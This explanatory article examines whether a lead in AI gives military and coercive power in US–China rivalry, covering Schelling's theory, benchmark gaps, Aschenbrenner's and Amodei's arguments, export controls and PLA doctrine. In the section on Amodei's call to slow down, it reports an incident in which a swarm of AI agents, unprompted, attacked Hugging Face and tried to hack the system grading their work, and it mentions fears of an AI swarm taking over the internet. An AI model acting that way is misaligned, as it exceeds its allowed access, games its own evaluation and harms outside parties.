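# AI capability, military advantage and coercive power in US–China competition

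## Coercive power and the military uses of AI

Much of the argument over artificial intelligence between the United States and China rests on the claim that a lead in AI now will later give a country the power to coerce others. Policymakers in Washington cite this as a reason to stay ahead, and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hold a similar view. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Beijing's plan to gain an edge on the United States by using AI throughout its armed forces, though the study considered success uncertain. Whether a gap of a few months between two companies' software matters to either country's security depends on whether the claim is true, and the claim involves several separate steps.

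### What coercion is

Coercion means getting another actor to do or not do something by threatening harm. The standard account is the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence," distinguishes coercion from brute force. An army that occupies an island by brute force only needs to be stronger than the defenders, whatever they want. A government that threatens to bomb the island's cities unless the defenders leave is coercing them, and its success depends on what they choose to do. They have to know what it demands, believe that it will carry out the threat if they refuse, and believe that they can escape the harm by complying.

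A lead affects the power to overpower an opponent differently from the power to hurt one. Two armies cannot both overpower each other, because opposing strengths cancel, but they can both hurt each other, and neither side's pain reduces the other's. A country that falls behind in AI might therefore lose battles it would once have won yet keep every means of hurting the leader, unless the leader's AI can find and destroy those means.

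Coercion takes two forms. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling calls a threat meant to prevent an action deterrence, and a threat meant to bring about or reverse one compellence. To deter, a state sets a limit and leaves the next move to the opponent. To compel, it usually has to take some action itself and continue until the opponent acts. It needs a deadline that gives the opponent enough time to comply but not enough to ignore the demand. It also has to make clear how much compliance is enough and that it will not demand more, an assurance that is hard to give in advance. A threat to fight if China attacks Taiwan is deterrence. A demand that China dismantle an AI programme or give up a territorial claim would be compellence, and a larger arsenal does not by itself solve the problems of timing and assurance.

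In August 1958, for example, the People's Republic of China began to shell Quemoy, a small island in the Taiwan Strait close to the Chinese coast and held by Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. Chiang's ally, the United States, was far stronger than China and had nuclear weapons, which China did not. No invasion followed, so American deterrence may well have worked. Washington also wanted the shelling to stop, but its strength did little to achieve this. After a short pause China resumed, and for most of the next twenty years it fired on alternate days. Schelling thought that Beijing enjoyed the American discomfort. It could stir up trouble when it liked, keep the crisis under control, and maintain just enough pressure that an American withdrawal would look like retreat. Presumably both sides could see that a war with China was too large a punishment for the harassment of one garrison.

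Vietnam was a more damaging failure. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, argues that the United States tried to coerce North Vietnam but was itself coerced, because the weaker side made victory require greater sacrifices than Americans would accept. Professionals confuse the terms too. A draft of American joint doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

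### From a better model to a concession

Participants in the debate tend to conflate a lead in AI models, a lead in fielded military systems, victory in battle, and coercive leverage. A country can have any of the first three without the next one on the list.

A lead in AI models produces a lead in fielded military systems only if a military task needs what the better model can do and the armed forces put it into service before the rival catches up. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that they have long to do so. The physics of the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built one, because enriched uranium is scarce and states can guard it. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods, and the main algorithmic ideas appear in open papers. He says rivals reproduce a breakthrough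 within months or even weeks. He adds that a model that runs well in a Virginia data centre is of no use on a ship with jammed communications unless it also runs on the ship's own hardware.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. One of them, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how the military assimilates it. But according to the paper, AI's skills in mathematics, coding, writing and other areas have tended to improve together, so whoever reaches one threshold first may reach many first. Dotterrer's argument is also stronger for ideas than for finished systems. American companies do not publish their best models, and easy copying of ideas has not so far closed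 the gap between those models and China's.

Fielded AI systems can bring victory only if they work in sufficient numbers against an enemy who adapts, and if they affect whatever decides that particular war. Better target recognition does not make up for a shortage of missiles. Pruet and colleagues describe how a modest lead could suddenly matter. In some operations, a move looks good unless the planner thinks a certain number of decisions ahead. If only one side's software can plan that far, that side can set traps the other cannot see. The advantage then appears suddenly at a threshold instead of growing in step with computing power. Pruet and colleagues reason from the structure of planning problems, using logistics as an illustration, but a real enemy who knows he is outclassed may refuse any move that looks attractive.

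Finally, a state has to turn military victory into leverage over its opponent. Schelling wrote that for most of history victory was "the price of admission", because an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could threaten the people behind it. France became vulnerable to such threats in 1940, once its military defenses had collapsed. Nuclear weapons now let a state do enormous harm without winning first. The loser of a conventional war over Taiwan could still destroy the winner's cities if it kept a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Against such an opponent, the winner could take or hold the island but could not dictate much beyond that.

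If AI gave a state a new way to hurt a rival, such as disabling its power grid with a cyberattack, that state might gain leverage without fighting a battle. It would still need to make a clear demand, set a deadline and credibly promise to stop if the rival complied.

Some writers think that a large enough lead would make these distinctions irrelevant. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom applied the term to an AI system, but people in the US–China debate apply it to states, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The closest precedent is probably the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, which did not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. However, the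 United States had few bombs then and little wish to use them, so the blockade is weaker evidence than it seems against the coercive power of a large lead.

Whether AI could produce such a lead depends partly on how capability grows. Pruet and colleagues describe three possibilities without choosing among them. If capability rises gradually with resources, the leader has somewhat better tools for some months. If it rises abruptly, a small lead could take one side past an important threshold before the other can respond. The third possibility lies between these two and is what they call "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cyber security.

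### What armed forces use AI for

The value of a lead in models also depends on the military function. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program and plan. Narrow systems do one task, such as recognising vehicles in video. The table lists one system for each main function. All are American, largely because the Pentagon publishes more about its programmes than the PLA does.

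| Function | Example | What it does | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Project Maven, begun 2017 | Picks out people and objects in drone video | Narrow at the start; reading and comparing large numbers of documents needs frontier models |
| Decision support | Thunderforge, contract of March 2025 | Helps staffs to draft and war-game plans | Frontier |
| Autonomous vehicles and weapons | Sea Hunter, a US Navy vessel | Steers itself for long voyages and in and out of port without a crew | Narrow |
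| Cyber operations | Atlantis, winner of a Pentagon research contest in August 2025 | Finds flaws in software and writes repairs | Older analysis tools combined with large language models |
| Logistics | DART, used for the 1991 Gulf War | Schedules the movement of troops and supplies | Narrow, and older than modern machine learning |
| Weapons research | OpenAI models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, 2025 | Assist scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory | Frontier |

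A lead in frontier AI matters most directly for planning, cyber operations and research. It matters much less for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A small model trained on the right images may be enough for these weapons, and cheap airframes and resistance to jamming matter more. A country could therefore trail in frontier models and still field better drones. This division is shifting, however. Pruet and colleagues note that general systems are taking over jobs that once needed specialised ones.

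The largest claims concern research. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the same paper supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the assumptions behind America's new Columbia-class missile submarines would be out of date before the last of the twelve had first deployed. The paper also concedes that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on the pace of science, so research is the function with the highest stakes and one of those with the thinnest evidence.

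### The balance in late 2026

The United States leads China in general AI capability, by a margin that depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in data through December 2025.

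Figures for the gap between the top American and Chinese AI models in 2026 seem to conflict. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a Stanford University estimate of 2.7 percent. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3 percent on a test called LiveBench, down from about 9 percent in May. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on another index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It suggested a gap of up to nine months.

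Timing is part of the explanation. Anthropic released a stronger model in between, and rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that an earlier Kimi model fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. The November index had also changed its method in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models. The tests are another part of the explanation. When both models already score above 80, their scores can't differ by much, and a 3 percent gap can correspond to many months of work.

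A gap in months is hard to measure because companies release models at intervals, so two scores seldom match exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the trailing model with the nearest leading model above or below it, which overstates or understates the delay, or can fit smooth curves to both countries' results. A lead of about six to nine months is a reasonable reading for late November 2026, though the upper end rests on a trade-press estimate.

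None of these numbers measures performance on a military task, and the gap in cyber capability may differ from the general gap. The numbers also don't show how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington that question and found nobody with a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans keep seeing China as catching up because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

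Her warning about resources applies to computing power and electricity. Dotterrer counts over four thousand data centres in the United States and roughly four hundred in China, and estimates that the big American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The number of data centres does not show how many AI chips they hold. Export policy also shifts the balance from month to month. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters ran mainly on that generation. By November 2026 Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed its releases as a result.

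National totals also don't measure what a government could use in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would better capture this: the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality, and the time it would need to switch its computers to a national purpose.

By Dotterrer's figures, China has more than double the electricity generating capacity of the United States and adds new capacity fifteen times faster. This lead matters for AI only where electricity is the main limit on data centres, and China seems to be shorter of chips than of power.

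China's lead is clearest in drone manufacturing, although the figures there are also the poorest. Industry estimates from the first half of the 2020s generally give DJI, based in Shenzhen, well over half of the world market for commercial drones, which are mostly small civilian aircraft. That share indicates that China has the factories, motors and batteries to build drones in bulk. It does not show how many military drones China could produce in a war, how well they would fly under jamming, or whether they could find a target without a pilot.

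## The case for a US lead

Americans who want to keep or widen their country's months-long lead in AI expect very capable AI soon. They expect it to speed up research, including research on AI itself, so that a small lead grows. They think the leader will turn that lead into better weapons, intelligence and cyber power, and that an authoritarian government with such power would coerce others. They conclude that democracies should develop it first and use the resulting strength for deterrence.

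The argument took this form in 2024. Mateusz, who examined it for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that American politicians and executives had talked of an AI race for years without making clear whether the prize was world domination or a larger market share. Two essays did the most to clarify this. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the military case in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who went on to run an AI investment fund. The other essay was *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Both men stand to profit if governments treat AI as vital to security, so each premise needs checking.

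### How a small lead could grow

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Superintelligence is a system far better than those people. Aschenbrenner found AGI by 2027 plausible, and Amodei wrote that systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that many people would see less urgency if AGI were far off. In June 2026, Amodei reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models wrote most of the code at major AI companies, four years after they could barely write a coherent line. This progress makes it easier to accept than it was in 2024 that AGI could arrive soon.

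In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one, a gain equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power. The likely obstacles he names are too few chips for experiments, tasks that still need people, and ideas that get harder to find, but he doubts that any of them would definitely slow progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains that software could advance fastest because better training methods and network designs raise performance on existing chips, without the wait for a new factory.

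In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) summarise the view that once AI does the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and at an increasing pace. The argument is strongest if software alone drives the acceleration. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the gains would spread across many countries and industries if the acceleration also required better chips and new chip factories.

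An example with invented numbers shows what "grow" means here. Suppose that a single number measures a state's AI capability, and that two states follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The leader starts at 3 and the follower at 2. With steady progress, each state adds 1 every six months. With compound progress, each adds half of what it already has. With runaway progress, the growth rate itself rises with capability. A state at 3 grows by 100 percent in the next six months, a state at 6 by 200 percent, and a state at 18 by 400 percent. Each cell in the table gives the leader first.

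| Months from start | Steady | Compound | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | 4 and 3 | 4.5 and 3 | 6 and 3 |
| 12 | 5 and 4 | 6.8 and 4.5 | 18 and 6 |
| 18 | 6 and 5 | 10.1 and 6.8 | 90 and 18 |

If progress accelerates, the capability gap between leader and follower grows even though the follower stays six months behind. With steady progress, the gap stays at 1. With compound progress, it more than triples in 18 months, although the leader always has one and a half times the follower's capability. With runaway progress, the gap grows from 1 to 72, and the leader ends with five times the follower's capability. In every column, the follower's number is the leader's number from the row above, which is six months earlier.

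The delay lengthens only if the leader is on a steeper path, for example because it has more chips, or finds a way to hold the follower back. Theft and copying shorten it. If runaway progress hit a limit at 90, the follower would reach it six months later and the gap would vanish. The leader therefore has limited time, and its lead is decisive only if it can do something irreversible in that time.

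It is unclear which column describes 2026. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He is well placed to see this from inside a leading AI company, but the share of code that models write measures how much work they do, not how much they speed up research. If coding took a third of a project's time and AI cut that to nothing, the project would run only one and a half times as fast.

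China's delay in late 2026 is close to its average since 2023, but all three columns predict a roughly constant delay, so the gap between the two countries does not settle the matter either. People who track the lead in months could miss a large change in how much advantage those months give.

### What the lead would buy

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, yet destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided bombs, sensors and tank sights. He argues that if superintelligence compresses a century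 of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar estimate for general technological progress, a century's worth in a decade. At that pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of technology at the normal rate, but the current US lead of six to nine months equals only five to seven and a half. Numbers, geography and training can outweigh a gap of that size. The coalition had also spent years buying its equipment and learning to use it, while a design that an AI system produced last month would still have to be turned into a weapon.

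Aschenbrenner says a lead of months could be decisive, but for a different reason. The first superintelligences might hack into an enemy's forces and shut them down, or guide small drone swarms against its leaders, before anyone had built much new hardware. This is possible, but the Gulf War is not a precedent for it. Later the leader would also gain an advantage in numbers, as robot factories produced millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks the leader's advantage would hold even against nuclear forces, which matters a great deal because a rival that can still retaliate keeps its power to hurt.

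Mateusz doubts that even a great advantage would let the United States impose its values on China at an acceptable moral cost. He counts Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures against far weaker opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. As he partly concedes, the island is a poor comparison because outsiders have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but mainly against plans to remake a rival's politics, which is much harder than stopping an invasion of Taiwan.

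### Why a democracy should lead

The argument so far applies to any government, including China's. The case for an American lead rests on a further claim about authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner argues that robots programmed to obey would remove this check, and that AI could assess every citizen for dissent, so a dictatorship might never end. The same ruler could also impose his will on other countries. Amodei is more guarded. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help autocrats.

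Neither man claims to know what Beijing would do with such power. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and argues from its record: the deaths under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threat to Taiwan. This argument needs only a fair chance of coercion, because the result would be so bad. The record is stronger evidence of how the Party would treat people it already rules, or claims to rule, than of what it would demand from the United States. Mateusz examined the evidence in early 2025 and found the Party mostly interested in particular applications of AI. He distinguishes its wish to lead in the technology from a wish for world domination.

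Aschenbrenner admits that the same power would tempt a democracy, but he trusts free societies to correct their errors. By January 2026 Amodei wanted an explicit limit. The Decoder reports that he asked democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

In 2024 Amodei proposed what he called an *entente strategy*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build larger systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its advantage, even a temporary one, to achieve "robust military superiority". It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, somewhat as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Eventually its isolated adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than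 continuing to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The entente asks China to abandon a contest, which goes well beyond deterrence. This is compellence, though with a reward attached. Beijing would have to believe that the reward would continue even after China lost the means to insist on it.

Aschenbrenner would offer a similar bargain, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thinks an earlier treaty is unrealistic. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either side little. But if a lead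 of a few months in AI is decisive, a state that cheats could win outright.

He also wants the lead for safety reasons. If the United States is only two months ahead, he expects it to race through the most dangerous stage without stopping. A two-year lead would let it delay for six months to make sure that it controls its own systems.

### Dominance, or not falling behind

Official documents adopt some of this argument's premises, though not always the same ones. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. That recommendation depends on most of the premises, including that China is racing too. The journalist Garrison Lovely, cited by Mateusz, pointed out that the commission gave no evidence of a Chinese government plan to gain a decisive advantage through AGI.

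The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This argument concerns market share as much as weapons, and it would hold without an intelligence explosion.

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon seeks dominance in military AI mainly by putting new systems into use quickly. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. He told the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where systems do not fully act as their makers intend.

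Others ask only that the United States not fall behind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". This group and those who want dominance can support the same policies while the lead is small. If China offered limits that both sides could verify, they would disagree about whether to accept them, because equality would satisfy only the first group.

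How much the difference matters depends on whether AI progress compounds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing is far less frightening if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, since other nations could resist the winner together and eventually catch up. If progress is runaway, a six-month delay leaves the follower with a fifth of the leader's capability, so even a government that wants only to be safe will try to get ahead. This is probably why Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies need to avoid "being overpowered", recommended superiority.

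### Export controls

If a lead of months matters, the obvious policy is to lengthen it. Chips are easier to restrict than ideas, which leak, or engineers, who change jobs, because only a few factories can make the best AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. With fewer chips, China can run fewer experiments and, once AI does the research, fewer automated researchers, so its AI progresses more slowly.

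Aschenbrenner called the controls prescient but did not expect them to be enough. He estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. He thought China could afford the difference, partly because chips make up only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to be the scarcer input for the largest projects, and China adds it much faster than the United States. He worried more about theft. He wrote that someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in an hour's call, and that a thief with a copy of the finished model would not need them. He therefore wanted the AI companies to tighten their security at once.

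So far chips have been scarcer for China than he expected, although he said that nobody knew how many it could make. Zhipu's delayed releases suggest that the controls have some effect.

US policy in late 2026 only partly follows the argument for a US lead. Washington lets approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 but makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad. This combination is odd if the lead is the top priority, because the United States can have a rented chip switched off in a crisis but cannot recall one that Nvidia has sold. However, the rented chips may be newer than the H200, and supporters of sales say these keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

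In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also backed measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

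### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei made these requests in an essay that mainly proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that he thinks AI's ability to build AI is accelerating. His second is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

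His plan has three steps, and AI training would continue throughout. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

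In 2024 Amodei told democracies to build larger systems quickly. He now gives more weight to the danger that a country could lose control of its AI, whether it is ahead or behind. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce that risk.

If American companies gave up a year or two of progress while Chinese companies kept their present pace, a US lead of six to nine months would become a deficit. Aschenbrenner also wanted to use part of the lead for safety, but he assumed it would be about two years. Amodei says the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. That requires China to slow down too, by agreement or for lack of chips, so the chip controls matter even more to his new position than to his old one. The United States would lose somewhat less of its lead if part of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying, because slower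 American progress would give them less to copy. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News the possibility of China refusing to slow down was the "hardest dilemma".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a complete stop or pause neither feasible nor desirable, and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants Washington to pursue coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls. He also proposed laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors by themselves. Such a limit would prevent runaway progress at American companies, but it would also give up the mechanism that was supposed to turn a small lead into a decisive one. That leaves mostly the defensive half of the entente, which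 aims to keep an authoritarian government from building AI first.

Altman said he agreed with the call for pacing. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script.

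## The Chinese case: intelligentized warfare and opposition to US dominance

American advocates of an AI lead want to keep an advantage, whereas Chinese military writers consider the United States stronger and hope that AI will change war enough for the PLA to overtake the US military. Chinese officials make a separate political argument that no country should use AI to dominate others and that Washington is trying to do so.

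The Chinese government has published little about how it would use AI to win a war. Xi Jinping and government plans set the goal, but *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The term means war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons throughout the force. Officers, engineers and academics fill in the details in journals and in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Their articles show which ideas the PLA allows into print, but are weaker evidence of what it has decided to do.

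### Overtaking on the bend

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplied ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization linked them through digital networks, and intelligentization adds AI. In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. That year Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a former Central Military Commission official, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve" (quoted in Bresnick).

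The image comes from motor racing. On a straight road, the car behind stays behind. Similarly, a military that buys what the leader already has stays behind, because the leader has decades of investment in aircraft carriers, satellites and networks, and much more experience of war. If a new stage of warfare makes those assets less valuable, the two sides start closer together. One writer in the PLA Daily compared the problems of present-day war to the horse manure on London's streets in the early 20th century, a problem nobody solved but which disappeared when cars replaced carriages. These articles also include the idea that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

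The overlap between the stages weakens this argument. AI needs digital records, good sensors and reliable data links, so an American lead in informatization carries over into the next stage. The United States is also adopting AI and has better models. The argument is more convincing for assets such as American submarines and large ships, which would lose much of their value if AI made them easy to find.

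### How AI is supposed to win

Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that the PLA Daily published in 2023 and counted 132 that dealt with intelligentization (*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Of these, 40 were about military decisions, 27 about unmanned weapons, 14 about attacks on an enemy's thinking and 10 about awareness of the battlefield.

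The most common hope is that AI will speed up decisions. Suppose a warship moves at 30 knots and a missile arrives 40 minutes after a satellite sees the ship. By then, the ship could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of where it was seen. If software cuts the delay to 20 minutes, the distance falls to 10 nautical miles and the missile has to search only a quarter of the area. AI can shorten the time needed to recognise the ship, choose a weapon and pass on the order, but not the missile's flight time.

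Some writers expect AI to take over decisions in three phases. First, a commander asks a language model about similar past wars. Next, the model drafts plans for reconnaissance and firing, and eventually for the whole operation. Finally, AI dominates decisions from planning through to combat. One reason they give is that AI may come to surpass most commanders, since it has outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam. But the exam doesn't test whether a model can handle an opponent who is trying to mislead it, as a commander must.

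A better argument is that China's lack of recent combat would matter less if AI could learn war the way the program AlphaZero mastered Go, by playing against itself without studying human games. However, AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go, while a war simulation's accuracy is limited by its designers' knowledge of how American weapons and commanders would behave.

The second mechanism is swarms of cheap unmanned weapons, which writers in the PLA Daily compare to flocks of birds or colonies of bees. Each machine is weak, but the machines share information and reorganise without central orders. Some writers imagine swarms that control the deep sea and attack ships from below, which would let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one.

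A third mechanism is to attack the enemy's command system. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power described "system destruction warfare" as probably China's main theory of how to fight. The PLA would strike communications, sensors and command posts so that the remaining forces could not act together, and AI would help find where strikes would do the most damage. This approach suits a weaker force because it does not require sinking a whole fleet. It could decide a battle for Taiwan, but in Schelling's terms it is mostly brute force. The United States would keep most of its power to hurt China unless the strikes also disabled American nuclear forces.

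Chinese theorists also want to attack an opponent's judgement directly, through what they call cognitive domain operations. They would use AI to analyse a population's online behaviour and send each group the messages or faked videos most likely to influence it. This comes closer to coercion than the other mechanisms because it targets the opponent's will. Beijing already combines military drills around Taiwan with messages that resistance is futile.

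Finally, AI is supposed to help commanders who have never fought, because China's last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. Since the mid-2010s, its military press has complained of officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises, failings it calls the "five incapables". Good software could help such officers, but they are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

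### The argument against American dominance

China's government makes the political argument against US dominance. In a 2021 position paper on military AI for a UN weapons conference, it said that countries must not use AI to pursue hegemony or to undermine the sovereignty and territorial security of others. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, language plainly aimed at American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

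The Chinese case is that US export controls are meant to keep China weak, and that China needs strong AI of its own because a government that depends on foreign chips and models can be cut off from them. The best evidence for this complaint comes from American sources, such as Amodei's plan to withhold chips and the Pentagon's open pursuit of dominance in military AI.

Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, however, so it could describe an invasion of the island as a defence of sovereignty. China also promises to use military AI only defensively, but its military writers discuss how to overtake the United States and strike first at US networks.

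Chinese scholars can be more candid than officials. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, reports Beijing's statements that it does not seek an AI arms race, but he argues that each country hopes to use AI to change the status quo in its own favour and that neither will volunteer concessions. Qi, who teaches at Peking University and does not speak for the government, fears that winning the race could still leave both countries without security. His account contradicts the idea that China is only reacting to American pressure, but it does not show that China wants to dominate the world, which is a much larger aim than matching or beating American forces near its own coast.

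### What the PLA tries to buy

Procurement documents are better evidence of what the PLA wants than theory is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Bresnick works, has collected thousands of them. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keywords and a language model to identify 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, covering contracts won by 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study reports 16 percent.

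Award notices contain few details about the product, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants. They gathered more than 9,000 from the same two years and read a large subset by hand. Most requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapon. The table lists each proposed mechanism with a request from the study and a difficulty that Chinese or American experts have raised.

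| Mechanism | What the PLA asked for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location | Data links often cannot carry video and sensor data fast enough |
| Swarms | Simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over more than 200 miles | Jamming can break the links on which a swarm depends |
| Attacks on the command system | Tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications | China's own networks are open to similar attacks |
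| Attacks on judgement | A library of faces, voices and scenes for making fake videos, with material in at least ten languages | An enemy can feed false information to Chinese software too |
| Help for commanders | Planning software for responding to major international events | China has almost no recent combat data |

Probasco and colleagues noticed many requests for ways to find ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. This emphasis is their judgement from reading the requests, which they did not count by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks. The collection also excludes classified material, which probably includes the most important programmes.

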